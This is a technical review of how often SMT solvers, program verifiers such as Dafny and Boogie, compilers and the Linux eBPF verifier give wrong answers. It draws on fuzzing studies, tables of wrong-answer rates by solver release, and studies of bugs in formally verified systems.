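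Many of the bugs never reached most users. The researchers tested the development versions of the solvers because developers want bug reports about their newest code. YinYang found 24 soundness bugs in Z3's development version by Winterer's count of affected versions, but only ten affected release 4.8.5. Of the 54 confirmed bugs of all kinds that TypeFuzz found in CVC4, 14 affected version 1.8, the latest release when the campaign began. Z3's developers had also asked Mansur and colleagues to test a new arithmetic solver before its release. Bugs caught before release are better evidence of how often programmers make mistakes than of the quality of the software people were using, although without fuzzing some would have ended up in a release.

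The table doesn't establish how much more reliable CVC4 was than Z3. Winterer and colleagues put equal effort into both and found nearly six times as many soundness bugs in Z3, but Z3 had almost twice as much code, and 126 of their reports involved its optional procedures for simplifying and solving formulas. The zero for STORM is even less informative, because OpFuzz found 27 soundness bugs in CVC4 at about the same time, and TypeFuzz found 24 more after developers had fixed many of the earlier ones. How many bugs a fuzzer finds depends on what formulas it can produce, so one fuzzer may find many bugs in a solver where another found none. The same ETH Zurich group's total for the two solvers had reached 483 soundness bugs by July 2024.

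Comparing two solvers also misses errors that they share. YinYang produced an unsatisfiable formula about strings to which both Z3 and CVC4 answered "sat". It caught the error because the way it had built the formula determined the right answer, whereas OpFuzz would have found no disagreement to report. Shared errors similarly let a false proof past both Lean's official kernel and nanoda. Comparison is also limited by what the second solver can answer. CVC4 often returned "unknown" or ran out of time on nonlinear arithmetic, and it rejected some formulas with features that only Z3 supported.

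YinYang also depends partly on the solvers it tests. The researchers labeled the seeds satisfiable or unsatisfiable by running Z3 on them and checking the results with CVC4. If both solvers were wrong about a seed, its label would be wrong, and the expected answer for any formula made from it might be wrong too. The developers examined each report, which would expose most false alarms, but a wrong label could also hide a bug.

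None of these figures measures how likely a solver is to be wrong about a formula from ordinary work. The fuzzers were designed to trigger errors, and 800 million attempts will turn up even very rare ones. The seeds give a better idea of ordinary use, since many come from real verification problems. Winterer and colleagues regularly ran both solvers on all of the roughly 319,000 seeds and "very rarely" found one that exposed a bug. Even this result probably makes the solvers look too reliable, because their developers had used the same benchmarks for years and had every reason to fix any errors on them. If a company sends a solver new formulas every day, about programs nobody has analysed before, the error rate will be somewhere between those for the seeds and the fuzzers' formulas.

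## Whether SMT solvers have become more reliable

Fuzzing campaigns tested different versions of the solvers with different kinds of formulas, so a drop in the number of bugs from one campaign to the next doesn't prove that the solvers improved. A fairer test is to give the same formulas to old and new releases. *Validating SMT Solvers for Correctness and Performance via Grammar-Based Enumeration* (Winterer and Su, 2024) did this for 61 releases of Z3, CVC4 and its successor cvc5, and its results are the closest available to a measured failure rate for SMT solvers. Wrong answers became much rarer, and the most recent releases tested gave none. But the formulas were very small, and other researchers have found wrong answers in some of the same releases with different formulas.

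### Testing every small formula

Winterer and Su's tool, ET, generates formulas in order of size rather than at random. It follows a grammar, which is a set of rules for building formulas. In the grammar for true and false values, the smallest formulas are "true", "false", "a" and "b", where a and b are variables. The next are "not true", "not a" and so on, followed by combinations such as "a and b".

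The researchers wrote eight grammars, each with two variables and two constants, for truth values, integers, real numbers, integers mixed with reals, bit-vectors, arrays, floating-point numbers and strings. ET generated the million smallest formulas from each grammar, and the researchers ran all 8 million on every release from November 2016 to March 2024. That took 488 million solver calls, with a limit of eight seconds each. They counted a Z3 answer as wrong if it differed from that of the latest cvc5 release, 1.1.2, and a CVC4 or cvc5 answer as wrong if it differed from that of the latest Z3 release, 4.13.0.

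This kind of testing gives a limited guarantee. If two solvers agree on every formula in a grammar up to a certain size, then any wrong answer in that range is one they both give. Random testing gives no such guarantee, because a million random formulas can include many near-duplicates and still leave out a short one that a solver gets wrong. In a separate search for new bugs, ET found one such formula that years of fuzzing had missed. cvc5 answered "unsat" to tan(sin(sin(a))) > a, where a is an integer, but the formula is true for a = −1, since the left side is then about −0.92.

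### Wrong answers by release

Each rate in this table is the number of wrong answers divided by 8 million calls. Where a row covers several releases, each release had the count shown.

| Releases | First of them released | Wrong answers per release | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z3 4.5.0 | November 2016 | 6,619 | 1 in 1,210 |
| Z3 4.6.0 | December 2017 | 7,134 | 1 in 1,120 |
| Z3 4.7.1 | May 2018 | 4,556 | 1 in 1,760 |
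| Z3 4.8.1 | October 2018 | 3,750 | 1 in 2,130 |
| Z3 4.8.3 | November 2018 | 554 | 1 in 14,400 |
| Z3 4.8.4 and 4.8.5 | December 2018 | 516 | 1 in 15,500 |
| Z3 4.8.6 and 4.8.7 | September 2019 | 785 | 1 in 10,200 |
| Z3 4.8.8 to 4.13.0 (no figure for 4.8.10) | May 2020 | 0 | – |
| CVC4 1.5 | July 2017 | 46,488 | 1 in 172 |
| CVC4 1.6 and 1.7 | June 2018 | 0 | – |
| CVC4 1.8 | June 2020 | 2 | 1 in 4 million |
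| cvc5 0.0.2 to 0.0.7 | October 2021 | 330 | 1 in 24,200 |
| cvc5 0.0.8 to 1.1.2 | March 2022 | 0 | – |

CVC4 1.5 accounts for 63% of all the wrong answers, so the average over all releases, about one in 6,500, isn't typical of any release. The table also counts wrongly answered formulas rather than distinct bugs. Six cvc5 releases in a row each had exactly 330 wrong answers, which suggests that the same bug, or the same few, went unfixed throughout.

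Winterer and Su give a chart instead of exact counts for the individual theories. The oldest Z3 release gave wrong answers about strings and floating-point numbers, and CVC4 1.5 gave wrong answers about strings and bit-vectors. The wrong answers in CVC4 1.8 and early cvc5 were in integer arithmetic, with and without real numbers.

Z3's count fell from 785 to zero between November 2019 and May 2020. The year-long OpFuzz campaign was running at the time, and Z3's developers were fixing the bugs it found, so fuzzing very probably caused much of this drop.

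Some of the zeros overstate a solver's reliability, because a solver can't be wrong about a formula it rejects. CVC4 1.7 rejected many string formulas that version 1.8 solved. Z3 4.8.8 likewise rejected many that 4.8.10 solved, though later releases of Z3 answered them and still made no mistakes.

Some wrong "sat" answers also seem to have been counted as invalid models. One of the array formulas has no solution, but cvc5 answered "sat" in every release from 0.0.2 to 1.0.2, including seven releases with a count of zero wrong answers. The researchers had switched on the solvers' own model checks, which stop a solver when its model doesn't satisfy the formula, so they probably recorded cases like this one as invalid models. The count of invalid models fell from 336 to 8 in version 1.0.3, the first release in which cvc5 got the array formula right. A wrong "unsat", the more dangerous error,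 comes with no model and so could not have been miscounted this way.

The number of invalid models cvc5 produced rose from 24 in version 1.0.5 to 13,598, or about one in 590 calls, in version 1.0.6, released in August 2023. The count was still the same in March 2024. Z3's count fell from 406,640 in version 4.8.6, about 5% of its calls, to zero in the latest releases.

### How far this applies to ordinary formulas

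Finding no errors in the 8 million formulas would put the error rate for users below about one in 2.7 million, with 95% confidence, only if the formulas were a random sample of what users send. Users rarely send formulas like these. A program verifier typically produces long formulas with many variables, statements about all values of some type, and several kinds of data at once. ET's formulas had at most two variables and no quantifiers ("for all" or "there exists"). Winterer and Su report that more than two thirds of the bugs in recent fuzzing campaigns involved quantifiers, a mode for asking a series of related questions, or other features missing from their grammars. Testing more formulas from the same grammars would not find those bugs.

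The study relies on the small-scope hypothesis, the idea that most bugs show up on small inputs. Of the failures it found, 99% occurred within the first 120,000 of a million formulas. That doesn't establish that formulas a thousand times longer would also add few failures. The study repeated the experiment with five, eight and ten variables and found progressively fewer failures. This is weaker support than it seems, because with more variables, many of the million smallest formulas were copies of each other with the variables renamed.

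The formulas that fuzzers use are unrepresentative in a different way. Formulas that expose bugs are quite different from ordinary ones. In *Validating SMT Solvers via Skeleton Enumeration Empowered by Historical Bug-Triggering Inputs*, Sun, Yang and colleagues compared 2,898 formulas from bug reports with samples of the same size from the standard benchmarks, many of which come from industry. They looked for types of basic statement that often occur together and found 108 such patterns in the bug reports. Only three of these also occurred in the benchmarks.

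They also ran around 400,000 benchmark formulas through both solvers in default mode. These runs executed only 37.0% of the lines of code in Z3 and 37.6% in cvc5. The rest of the code could contain many bugs that people who use similar formulas wouldn't encounter unless they turned on an option or used a newer feature.

### Bugs in releases with no wrong answers

Other fuzzers have found many bugs that ET missed with its small formulas. Sun and colleagues built HistFuzz using what they had learned from old bug reports. It takes the skeleton of a formula that once triggered a bug, meaning its pattern of "and", "or", "for all" and so on, and fills it with basic statements from other such formulas. A formula's skeleton can affect whether it triggers a bug. When the researchers had Z3 simplify old bug-triggering formulas into equivalent ones, 31% of the new versions no longer triggered any bug.

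Between December 2021 and August 2022, HistFuzz found 111 confirmed bugs in Z3 and cvc5, including 15 soundness bugs. One of these had been in Z3 since version 4.8.8, the first Z3 release in which ET found no wrong answers.

Kim, So and Oh, in *DIVER*, took another approach. Their tool Diver starts from a formula with a known solution and changes it at random, but keeps the new formula only if the old solution still satisfies it. Take this formula, which x = 3 and y = 1 satisfy:

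- 0 ≤ y and x = 2 + y

Diver might replace the first y with (y − 1)/x:

- 0 ≤ (y − 1)/x and x = 2 + y

With x = 3 and y = 1, the fraction is 0, so the formula is still true and a solver that answers "unsat" is wrong. Most random changes would make the formula false for these values, so Diver first works out which values each part of the formula can take. The first y can become anything at least 0, while the second must remain equal to 1, so Diver is about a thousand times as likely to change the first y as the second.

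Because this method needs no second solver, it can test functions that only one solver has. Diver found 12 bugs that led to a wrong "unsat": six in Z3, four in cvc5 and two in dReal. The developers had confirmed nine of them when the paper appeared. The Z3 bugs affected version 4.11.0 and the cvc5 bugs affected versions 1.0.0 or 1.0.1, all of which have a zero in the table above. One of the bugs in CVC had gone unnoticed for two years. It was an error in the solver's reasoning, which relied on an assumption about the length of a string that did not always hold.

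Six of the confirmed bugs concerned strings, three in each solver. This weakens Winterer and Su's conclusion that both solvers have long been "stable" on strings. But some of the disagreement probably arises because 17 of the 25 bugs of all kinds that Diver found needed at least one optional setting, while the 61-release study used the solvers' defaults.

### Fewer bugs or worn-out methods?

OpFuzz found 184 soundness bugs in a year and TypeFuzz found 73 in about eight months. No later campaign has come close:

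| Tool | Confirmed bugs in Z3 and cvc5 | Soundness bugs in Z3 | Soundness bugs in cvc5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HistFuzz | 111 | 9 | 6 |
| Diver | 19 | 6 | 4 |
| ET | 84 | 2 | 11 |
| Once4All | 43 | 3 | 1 |
| Typos | 37 | not given | not given |

Diver's figures include three unconfirmed bugs in Z3 and leave out wrong "sat" answers, which Diver can't detect. ET's row covers the search for new bugs in the solvers' development versions, in which Winterer and Su allowed up to five variables.

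Once4All uses the language model GPT-4 to read the documentation for each kind of data and write a program that generates suitable statements. Like HistFuzz, it then puts these statements into the skeletons of old formulas. *Once4All* (Sun, Yang and Zhou, 2025) reported 45 bugs, including 35 crashes and only four soundness bugs. Three of the Z3 bugs had been in releases for more than six years, so every earlier campaign had missed them.

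The falling counts reflect the size of the testing campaigns as well as the quality of the solvers, so they don't show that few soundness bugs remain. YinYang found 39 soundness bugs with about 800 million formulas, while Once4All found its four with about ten million, which is roughly eight times as many per formula. The higher rate doesn't mean that the solvers got worse, because Once4All started from formulas that had triggered bugs before.

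There is good evidence that older fuzzing methods now find few bugs in SMT solvers. Sun and colleagues ran six earlier fuzzers for 24 hours each on recent releases, and none found more than three known bugs. Kim and colleagues gave five older tools the same starting formulas and settings with which Diver had found its 25 bugs. Over 30 one-hour runs per formula, the five tools together found seven of those bugs, but none of the 12 that were soundness bugs. This comparison favours Diver, because Diver had already succeeded on those formulas. Even when a fuzzer finds nothing, the solver may still have bugs of kinds that the fuzzer cannot find.

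The small overlap between the bugs that different fuzzers find also suggests that many bugs remain. In 120 hours of testing on older releases of Z3 and CVC4, HistFuzz found 11 bugs, and none of the four earlier fuzzers found more than two of them. If few bugs were left, the fuzzers would probably have found mostly the same ones. This evidence isn't conclusive, because fuzzers that test different parts of a solver will find different bugs even when few remain.

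The most recent campaign supports the same conclusion. Maltsis and Winterer (2026) built Typos, which uses a language model to mark each expression in existing test files with its type, so that the tool can later replace expressions with others of the same type. In six months they tested 27 programs, including compilers for C, Go and Rust, and found 128 new bugs. Of these, 39 were in Z3 and cvc5, and the developers have fixed 26 of those 39. Maltsis and Winterer don't say how many were soundness bugs, but they describe one in Z3. Z3 returned "sat" for a formula that requires integers a and b with 12 = b · (a/0.57936). No such integers exist, because their product would have to be 6.95232, which isn't a whole number.

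On balance, both explanations are right. Results on ET's fixed set of formulas show that the solvers now make far fewer mistakes on simple questions about established kinds of data. Elsewhere, the falling counts are poor evidence of greater reliability, because new methods keep finding wrong answers that the old ones missed.

### New features bring new bugs

Reliability can also fall when developers add or rewrite code. CVC4 1.7 made no mistakes on ET's formulas, but its successors did, and the 330 wrong answers in early cvc5 came just after a major overhaul. HistFuzz found 26 of its 59 confirmed bugs in an optional new Z3 core, which the developers hoped to make the default eventually. ET found that the same core answered "unsat" to a formula that any negative integer satisfies. When Winterer and Su reported four other bugs in the core, the developers declined to fix them because it was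 too early.

New theories carry a similar risk. Eleven of the bugs Once4All found involved recent additions or features that only one solver has, and one was in cvc5's arithmetic for finite fields, introduced in 2022. The simplest finite fields consist of the whole numbers below some prime p, with results reduced to their remainder after division by p. The operation `ff.bitsum` multiplies the values in a list by 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, then adds them up, as in reading a binary number. For constants, cvc5 left out the multiplication, so a 1 in second place counted as 1 instead of 2.

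Sun and colleagues class this as an invalid-model bug, but a mistake like this can also cause a worse error, a wrong "unsat". Suppose that p is 3 and the solver reads v² + 2 = 0 as v² + 1 = 0. The original equation has the solutions v = 1 and v = 2, since 1 + 2 = 3 and 4 + 2 = 6 are both multiples of 3. The misread equation has no solution, so the solver would return "unsat".

People use finite-field solvers to check programs for zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove that a computation is correct without revealing its secret inputs. These programs turn the computation into equations over a finite field. If the equations allow two different outputs for the same input, someone could prove a false result. A checker can use the solver to search for two such outputs, but it would miss them if the solver wrongly returned "unsat".

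Users can lower the risk by choosing a published release over the development version. Of HistFuzz's 111 bugs, only 46 affected the latest releases when the campaign began, and most of Once4All's affected only development versions. Using default settings and long-established theories is also safer. These choices don't protect against bugs like the three that stayed in Z3's releases for over six years.

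## Testing program verifiers and verified programs

An SMT solver is only one part of a program verifier. Other code translates the program into formulas for the solver, and a compiler separately translates it into executable code. If any of these parts has a bug, a program can pass verification and still be faulty. Researchers have tested most of these parts, and some have looked for bugs in systems that others had already verified.

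### From source code to running program

Irfan, Porncharoenwase and colleagues (2022), in *Testing Dafny (Experience Paper)*, use a small method much like this one:

```
method BitToBool(i: int) returns (b: bool)
  ensures b == (i == 1)
{
  if i == 1 { b := true; }
  else { assert i == 0; b := false; }
}
```

The method converts 1 to true and 0 to false. The `assert` requires i to be 0 in the second branch. A caller can pass in 2, which also reaches that branch, so Dafny should reject the method.

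Dafny first translates the method into Boogie's language, which has two similar-looking commands, `assert` and `assume`. If the condition is false, an execution that reaches `assert` fails, while one that reaches `assume` stops without failing. Translators use `assume` for facts that the verifier may take for granted, such as a method's precondition. Here Dafny must produce `assert i == 0`. If a bug made it produce `assume i == 0`, Boogie would disregard the case i = 2 and find no error. Such a mistake could occur in many places, since the Dafny-to-Boogie translator has about 17,200 lines of code, according to *Towards Trustworthy Automated Program Verifiers* (Parthasarathy, Dardinier and colleagues, 2024).

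Boogie then turns its version of the program into formulas. A failure in the second branch requires i ≠ 1 and i ≠ 0. The value i = 2 satisfies this, so a correct solver answers "sat" and Dafny reports the error. If Boogie overlooked the branch, the solver would never receive the formula. The axioms that accompany the formulas can also be wrong. Boogie has no built-in heap, the memory that holds a program's objects, so translators describe the heap with axioms. If the axioms contradict each other, nothing satisfies them, so the solver correctly answers "unsat" to every formula and every program passes. Even when the formulas are correct, the solver may give a wrong "unsat", like those that fuzzing exposed.

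A programmer can repair the method by adding the precondition `requires i == 0 || i == 1`. Dafny then accepts the method, and a compiler translates it into C#, Java, Go or another language. The verifier does not check the compiled code, so if the compiler translated "equal" as "not equal", the program would return the opposite of what Dafny had proved. The compiled method also does not enforce the precondition on callers outside Dafny, so a Java program could still pass in 2.

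### Programs with a known verdict

A fuzzer for verifiers has the same difficulty as one for solvers, because it must know whether the verifier ought to accept each program. Irfan and colleagues, most of them at Amazon Web Services, built a tool called XDsmith that gets around this by generating programs with only one possible execution:

1. Generate a random program with no loops or recursion, starting from a main method that takes no input.
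2. Run it and record the inputs and outputs of every method.
3. Give each method a precondition and a postcondition that state exactly these values.
4. Add assertions that are true in this run, or false ones if the program is meant to be faulty.
5. Run the verifier. If it accepts a faulty program, it has a soundness bug. If it rejects a correct one, it may have a completeness bug.

XDsmith ran on 100 machines for three months and led to the discovery of 31 bugs, all of which Dafny's developers confirmed. Eleven were in the verifier, 19 in the compilers and one in the code that prints programs. Only three of the verifier's bugs were soundness bugs, and the programs designed to reveal such bugs exposed none of them. Irfan and colleagues found two while testing the compilers and one by hand while writing down Dafny's rules for XDsmith.

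The two soundness bugs they describe are also fairly mild. In one, the verifier accepted a program that creates an array without giving its length, which Dafny forbids, but the C# compiler rejected the translated program. In the other, the verifier allowed a set of functions, although Dafny requires that set elements can be compared for equality, and functions can't be. In both cases the verifier missed a violation of the language's rules but did not prove a false assertion.

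This is a good result for Dafny, but only for simple programs. The preconditions fixed every input to a single value, so the verifier mostly had to evaluate calculations. The programs had no loops and did not modify objects in memory, and their specifications had no "for all" or "there exists". These are the features that make verification hard. Verifying a hundred of the generated programs ran less than a third of the verifier's code in total.

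In *Model-Based Testing of an Intermediate Verifier Using Executable Operational Semantics*, Losavio, Paganoni and Furia (2025) tested Boogie by itself. They precisely defined how programs in a small subset of Boogie's language run, generated three million random programs, executed each one according to the definition and compared the outcome with Boogie's verdict. They found no soundness bugs, but in 65,332 cases, about 2%, Boogie failed to verify a program that runs without error. Programs in the subset had a single procedure with integers and Booleans. They could contain loops but lacked `assume`, axioms and procedure calls, which are important in the programs that Dafny sends to Boogie. Only programs with a failing assertion can reveal a soundness bug, so fewer than three million of the tests could have found one.

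Both studies found far more completeness bugs than soundness bugs, and users do too. Donaldson (2026), in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*, cites reports from Amazon that Dafny sometimes stops accepting code after a small, seemingly unrelated edit, which delayed deployments in one project. Programmers notice such failures immediately, but they have no reason to investigate when a verifier wrongly accepts a program, so user complaints are a poor guide to how often that happens.

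Other verifiers have had less of this kind of testing. In *Crash-free Deductive Verifiers*, Nauta, Gerhold and Huisman (2026) fuzzed VerCors, which verifies concurrent programs, and then VeriFast, Viper and Dafny. They looked only for crashes. VerCors had several, including one in its C++ part caused by names made up only of the letters u and l. VeriFast had three faults, two of them new, and Viper had one that was already known. They found no crashes in Dafny, and suspect this is because other researchers had already fuzzed it.

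### Bugs in Dafny's compilers

Irfan and colleagues found nearly twice as many bugs in Dafny's compilers as in its verifier. Some of these made a correct program compute the wrong result. One involved multisets, which are sets that can contain the same element several times. The test program took a multiset containing only 12, set the number of 12s to zero, and called the result a. It then printed whether a contained 12 and whether a equalled a multiset containing only 42. Four compilers gave four different answers:

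| | Does a contain 12? | Is a equal to the multiset of 42? |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | no | no |
| Java | no | no |
| C# | yes | no |
| Go | no | yes |
| JavaScript | yes | yes |

The faulty versions kept an entry for 12 with a count of zero, while other parts of their code assumed that every count was positive.

Comparing compilers, like comparing solvers, can't reveal a mistake that they all make. Every Dafny compiler translated "is a superset of" as "is a subset of", so every compiled program evaluated "{1} is a superset of {1, 2}" as true. XDsmith ran the program, recorded this wrong answer and asserted it. It caught the bug only because the verifier rightly rejected the assertion.

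In 2024, Donaldson, Sheth and colleagues tested more of Dafny with two new fuzzers, described in *Randomised Testing of the Compiler for a Verification-Aware Programming Language*. Both fuzzers handle loops, and one also handles object-oriented code. They compute a program's correct output independently of Dafny, so in principle they can catch errors that all the compilers share. They found 24 bugs that XDsmith could not have found. The researchers class nine as soundness bugs, meaning the compiled program runs but misbehaves, and Dafny's developers had labelled five of those as soundness bugs too. The other 15 made the compiler crash or produce code that is invalid in the target language.

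One of the nine involved a program that puts a single array into a set and asserts that the set has one element. The assertion is true in Dafny, but the compiled Java program gave the size as 2. In another, the compiled Java program treated two separately created arrays as the same object because their contents matched.

Donaldson and colleagues call compiler bugs "arguably worse" than bugs in the verifier, since neither verification nor a review of the source code can catch them. Ordinary testing can, because a miscompiled program gives wrong results when it runs. But a team might skip testing because the program was verified, and many of these bugs need an unusual combination of features that a test suite might not include. Dafny's own compiler tests ran 74% of the compiler's code, far more than any of the fuzzers did, but missed all 24 bugs.

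The developers have since tried to catch such bugs earlier. *Compiler Fuzzing in Continuous Integration a Case Study on Dafny* describes a system that fuzzes each change to the compiler as part of Dafny's routine checks. Its creators found three more bugs while building it.

### Model checkers and static analysers

Software model checkers explore the states that a program can reach, looking for one that violates a given property. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in Software Model Checkers*, Zhang, Su and colleagues (2019) tested CPAchecker, CBMC and SeaHorn, three model checkers for C. Using an idea similar to XDsmith's, they ran each test program, recorded which branches it took and how often, and then queried the model checker about those branches. They found 62 bugs, and the developers confirmed 58.

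More recent figures come from SV-COMP, an annual competition that runs verifiers on programs and compares their verdicts with the expected ones. *A Formal Semantics for Java Symbolic Evaluation using Large-Block Encoding* (2026) reports that four of the seven Java tools gave 21 wrong verdicts between them in the 2026 competition, 14 of them from JBMC. These totals don't separate missed errors from false alarms. The expected verdicts can also be wrong, because the organisers often add programs with provisional verdicts and revise them when a tool finds an error that nobody had noticed. If every tool misses such an error, the competition scores them all as correct.

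Static analysers examine a program without running it, usually for a fixed set of faults and without a specification from the user. *Differentially Testing Soundness and Precision of Program Analyzers* (2018) inserted assertions into existing C programs and compared the answers of six analysers, four of which had soundness or completeness problems. Another method is to compare an analyser's conclusions with what happens when the program runs. If the analyser has concluded that x is always positive at some point in the program, a tester can insert a check for that and run the program. Researchers tested the C analyser Frama-C partly in this way, and its developers fixed fifty bugs as a result. *Checkification* (2025) turned an analyser's conclusions into run-time checks and found bugs in the analyser's experimental parts but none in the most mature ones. Newer features had more bugs in SMT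 solvers too.

Some analysers miss things by design, as ESC/Java does with long loops, and it can be hard for an outsider to tell a design decision from a bug. *Agentic Root Cause Reasoning and Localization of Unsoundness in Static Call Graph* (2026) looked at three Java tools that work out which methods can call which others. An AI-based system traced the calls they missed to 25 groups of causes. The researchers reported 12 of these to the tools' maintainers. The maintainers of one tool, Soot, confirmed four of the five reports they received, fixed three, and planned to deal with the fourth in a commercial version.

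### The Linux eBPF verifier

For most verifiers, a wrong acceptance matters only if the program happens to be faulty, but the eBPF verifier in Linux also has to stop programs that people have made faulty on purpose. eBPF lets users load small programs into the kernel, the core of the operating system, for tasks such as monitoring network traffic. The verifier first checks, among other things, that each program can't read or write memory it has no right to use. A compiler then turns the program into machine code, which runs inside the kernel.

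Part of the verifier's job is to work out what values each variable can have. If a program reads entry i of a ten-entry table, the verifier must show that i is always between 0 and 9. If it makes an arithmetic mistake and concludes that i is at most 9 when i can be 1,000, it will accept a program that reads memory far outside the table. *SafeBPF* (2024) explains that accepted programs share the kernel's memory and run without further checks. An attacker could therefore gain access to all of the kernel's memory. One such vulnerability, CVE-2021-3490, came from an error in how the verifier tracked the range of 32-bit numbers.

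*SafeBPF* counts 41 known vulnerabilities related to the eBPF verifier, 28 of which concern memory safety. Most Linux distributions now turn eBPF off by default for ordinary users, so an attacker usually needs special privileges to load a program. This limits the damage from any bug in the verifier, including undiscovered ones.

In *eBPF Security in the Wild*, Chen, Ming and colleagues (2026) counted far more faults by including fixes that never got a public vulnerability number. Of the 2,766 vulnerabilities they collected, 520 were in the verifier, 222 in the compiler and 1,851 in the code that supports eBPF programs while they run. The 520 include every kind of fault in the verifier's code, not only cases where it wrongly accepted a program. Even a perfect verifier would leave most of the recorded vulnerabilities in place. Public vulnerability records supplied only 7% of the collection,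 which suggests that counts based on them are much too low.

The verifier is hard to get right partly because it changes with every kernel release. *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (2024) also mentions shortcuts as a source of error. To finish in reasonable time, the verifier skips paths through a program that look equivalent to ones it has already checked. If it wrongly treats two paths as equivalent, it can miss an unsafe one. Fuzzing has had limited success. When Chen and colleagues ran the kernel fuzzer Syzkaller for 72 hours on an older version of Linux, it reached code in all three parts, but the faults it found came from a narrow range of problems in the supporting code. As with SMT solvers, code coverage was a poor guide to how well the testing worked.

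A program can also be wrong even when the verifier correctly accepts it. *Heimdall* (2026) describes nine bugs in real eBPF programs that had passed the verifier. The programs' developers have acknowledged and fixed eight of them. In one case, a program passed on memory it had never initialized, which the verifier is designed to allow for privileged monitoring programs.

Blockchain systems also depend on checkers that attackers may try to fool. A zero-knowledge virtual machine runs a program and produces a cryptographic proof of the output, so that others can check the result without rerunning the program. *ARGUZZ* (Hochrainer, Wüstholz and Christakis, 2025) tested six of these machines by corrupting the run and seeing whether the unmodified checker still accepted the proof. It found three soundness bugs and eight completeness bugs. One of these bugs made RISC Zero accept a proof that dividing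 7 by 5 leaves a remainder of 0. Security auditors had already examined RISC Zero, and its developers paid $50,000 for the bug report.

### Bugs in verified systems

Testing a verifier shows how often the tool fails, but not how often a verified system does. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues examined three systems that run across several computers: IronFleet, which Microsoft researchers verified with Dafny, and Verdi and Chapar, which their creators verified with Coq. Through code review and testing, they found 16 bugs:

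| Where the bug was | Bugs |
|---|---|
| Unverified code that connects the verified part to the network, disk and operating system | 11 |
| Specifications | 3 |
| Verification tools | 2 |
| Verified protocols | 0 |

The researchers found no mistakes in the verified protocols, although protocols for distributed systems are notoriously easy to get wrong. Most of the bugs they did find arose because the proofs relied on assumptions that the surrounding code did not satisfy. For example, a proof might assume that the network delivers each message at most once, while the code uses a network service that can deliver the same message twice. Some of the bugs crashed servers or gave clients wrong results.

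The two tool bugs are the closest to the subject of the earlier sections, because either could let an incorrect program pass verification. They make up an eighth of the total, but 16 bugs in three research systems are too few to give a reliable proportion. The study also counts only the bugs that reviewers and testers could find in 2017, and they could spot a missing check in network code more easily than a rare error inside a solver.

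*MutDafny* (2025) describes a tool that looks for weak specifications, like the one that let `y := 0` pass as an absolute value. The tool inserts errors into a verified program and checks whether Dafny still accepts it. If it does, the specification is usually too weak, but Dafny could also have a soundness bug, or the change may not have affected what the program does.

Developers can also use ordinary tests to check the boundary between verified and unverified code. When a Dafny program uses an external library, the programmer writes a specification for the library, which Dafny assumes is correct. *A Toolkit for Automated Testing of Dafny* (Fedchin, Dean and colleagues) presents tools that check these specifications while the program runs. The same tests can check postconditions that Dafny has already proved, and a failure might reveal an error in the compiler.

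### A proof for every translation

Fuzzing can find errors in a translator but can't show that there are none. One could instead prove the translator correct, but the existing ones are large, change often and use programming languages that nobody has fully defined in mathematical terms. Parthasarathy and colleagues chose to prove each individual translation correct. They worked on Viper, an intermediate language that verifiers for Go, Rust, Python and Java use. One of Viper's back ends translates its programs into Boogie. The researchers changed fewer than 500 lines of this translator so that it keeps a record of the choices it makes, and then used the record as follows:

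1. Viper translates a program into Boogie's language.
2. From the record, it generates a proof for Isabelle. The proof shows that whenever the Viper program can fail, the Boogie program can fail too.
3. Isabelle checks the proof.
4. If the Boogie program can't fail, it follows that the Viper program can't either.

Step 3 would catch the mistaken `assume` in the first example. With i = 2, the original program fails at the assertion, but the translated one stops without failing. The proof can't be completed because no failure in the translation matches the one in the original.

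Some real translations are much less direct. When one method calls another, Viper does not check at the call that the called method's specification makes sense, because it checks this once elsewhere. This saves time, but a later change to the other check could make the shortcut unsound. The generated proof therefore has to show that the other check takes place.

Parthasarathy and colleagues tried this on 72 files containing 299 methods, mostly from the test suites of Viper and tools that use it. Isabelle accepted every proof, taking 39 seconds per file on average and about four minutes for the slowest. That is too slow to repeat after every edit, but acceptable before a release. The files were fairly short, averaging 54 lines, and the researchers rewrote some to avoid unsupported features. The supported subset leaves out loops, which they say would be easy to add, and several advanced features.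 They also switched off some simplifications that Viper normally applies to its output. The results show that the method works on real translator code, but only for part of what Viper's users write.

A user who has such a proof no longer needs to trust the translator, but Isabelle must still be sound, and the researchers' mathematical definitions of Viper and Boogie must match how people understand the two languages. Boogie must also produce the right formulas, and the solver must check them correctly. The same group had earlier generated proofs for Boogie's step from programs to formulas, but only for a subset of the language, which they would have to extend before combining the two sets of proofs. For Go or Java code, the user must also trust the translation into Viper, which these proofs don't cover.

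Another option is to build a new tool and prove it correct once. *Verified VCG and Verified Compiler for Dafny* (2026) does this for part of Dafny, including loops, arrays and mutually recursive methods. Its proofs cover the step that produces the formulas and the compiler, so they also address miscompilation, which proofs about Viper's translation can't. But they don't make the existing Dafny safer. As Losavio and colleagues point out about Boogie, a verified replacement would have to match the original's speed and features before users could simply switch to it.

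Neither approach helps with a weak specification or with unverified code around the verified part. These two problems accounted for 14 of the 16 bugs in the three distributed systems.

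## False acceptances in ordinary use and in AI theorem proving

Most of the bugs described so far were found by people looking for them, and most of the false proofs that exploit them were demonstrations. But soundness bugs in SMT solvers have also harmed real work. Nearly all those that people reported in Z3 and CVC4 before the fuzzing campaigns had first made some other program go wrong. In proof assistants, the known cases of harm came from a fault in Lean's error reporting and from theorem statements that didn't mean what their authors intended, rather than from kernel bugs.

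### Has a kernel bug spoilt a published proof?

No entry in Rocq's bug list mentions a withdrawn theorem, and the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture misled nobody for long. In *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, Rute (2025) described proofs that exploit quirks of Lean as "rare so far". Rute found that cranks usually can't get their files to compile and that legitimate users seemed to use Lean correctly. In the same thread, Niels Voss listed more than a dozen discussions since 2023 about whether to trust Lean proofs. Only one was about a kernel soundness bug, which Carneiro had found in May 2025 while developing lean4lean. Voss mentioned no theorem that depended on it.

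Some published proofs used `native_decide`, a risky command because it trusts Lean's compiler. It appears in the AI-written solutions to International Mathematical Olympiad problems that the company Harmonic released in July 2025. Kim Morrison reviewed each use by hand and judged them all fine, though a bit scary because they triggered internal errors when they ran. *A more robust RL pipeline?* (GasStationManager, 2025) reports that 11 published solutions from another AI system, Kimina-Prover, also used the command. GasStationManager examined one of them more closely, with a language model's help, and found that it only counted the members of a small set.

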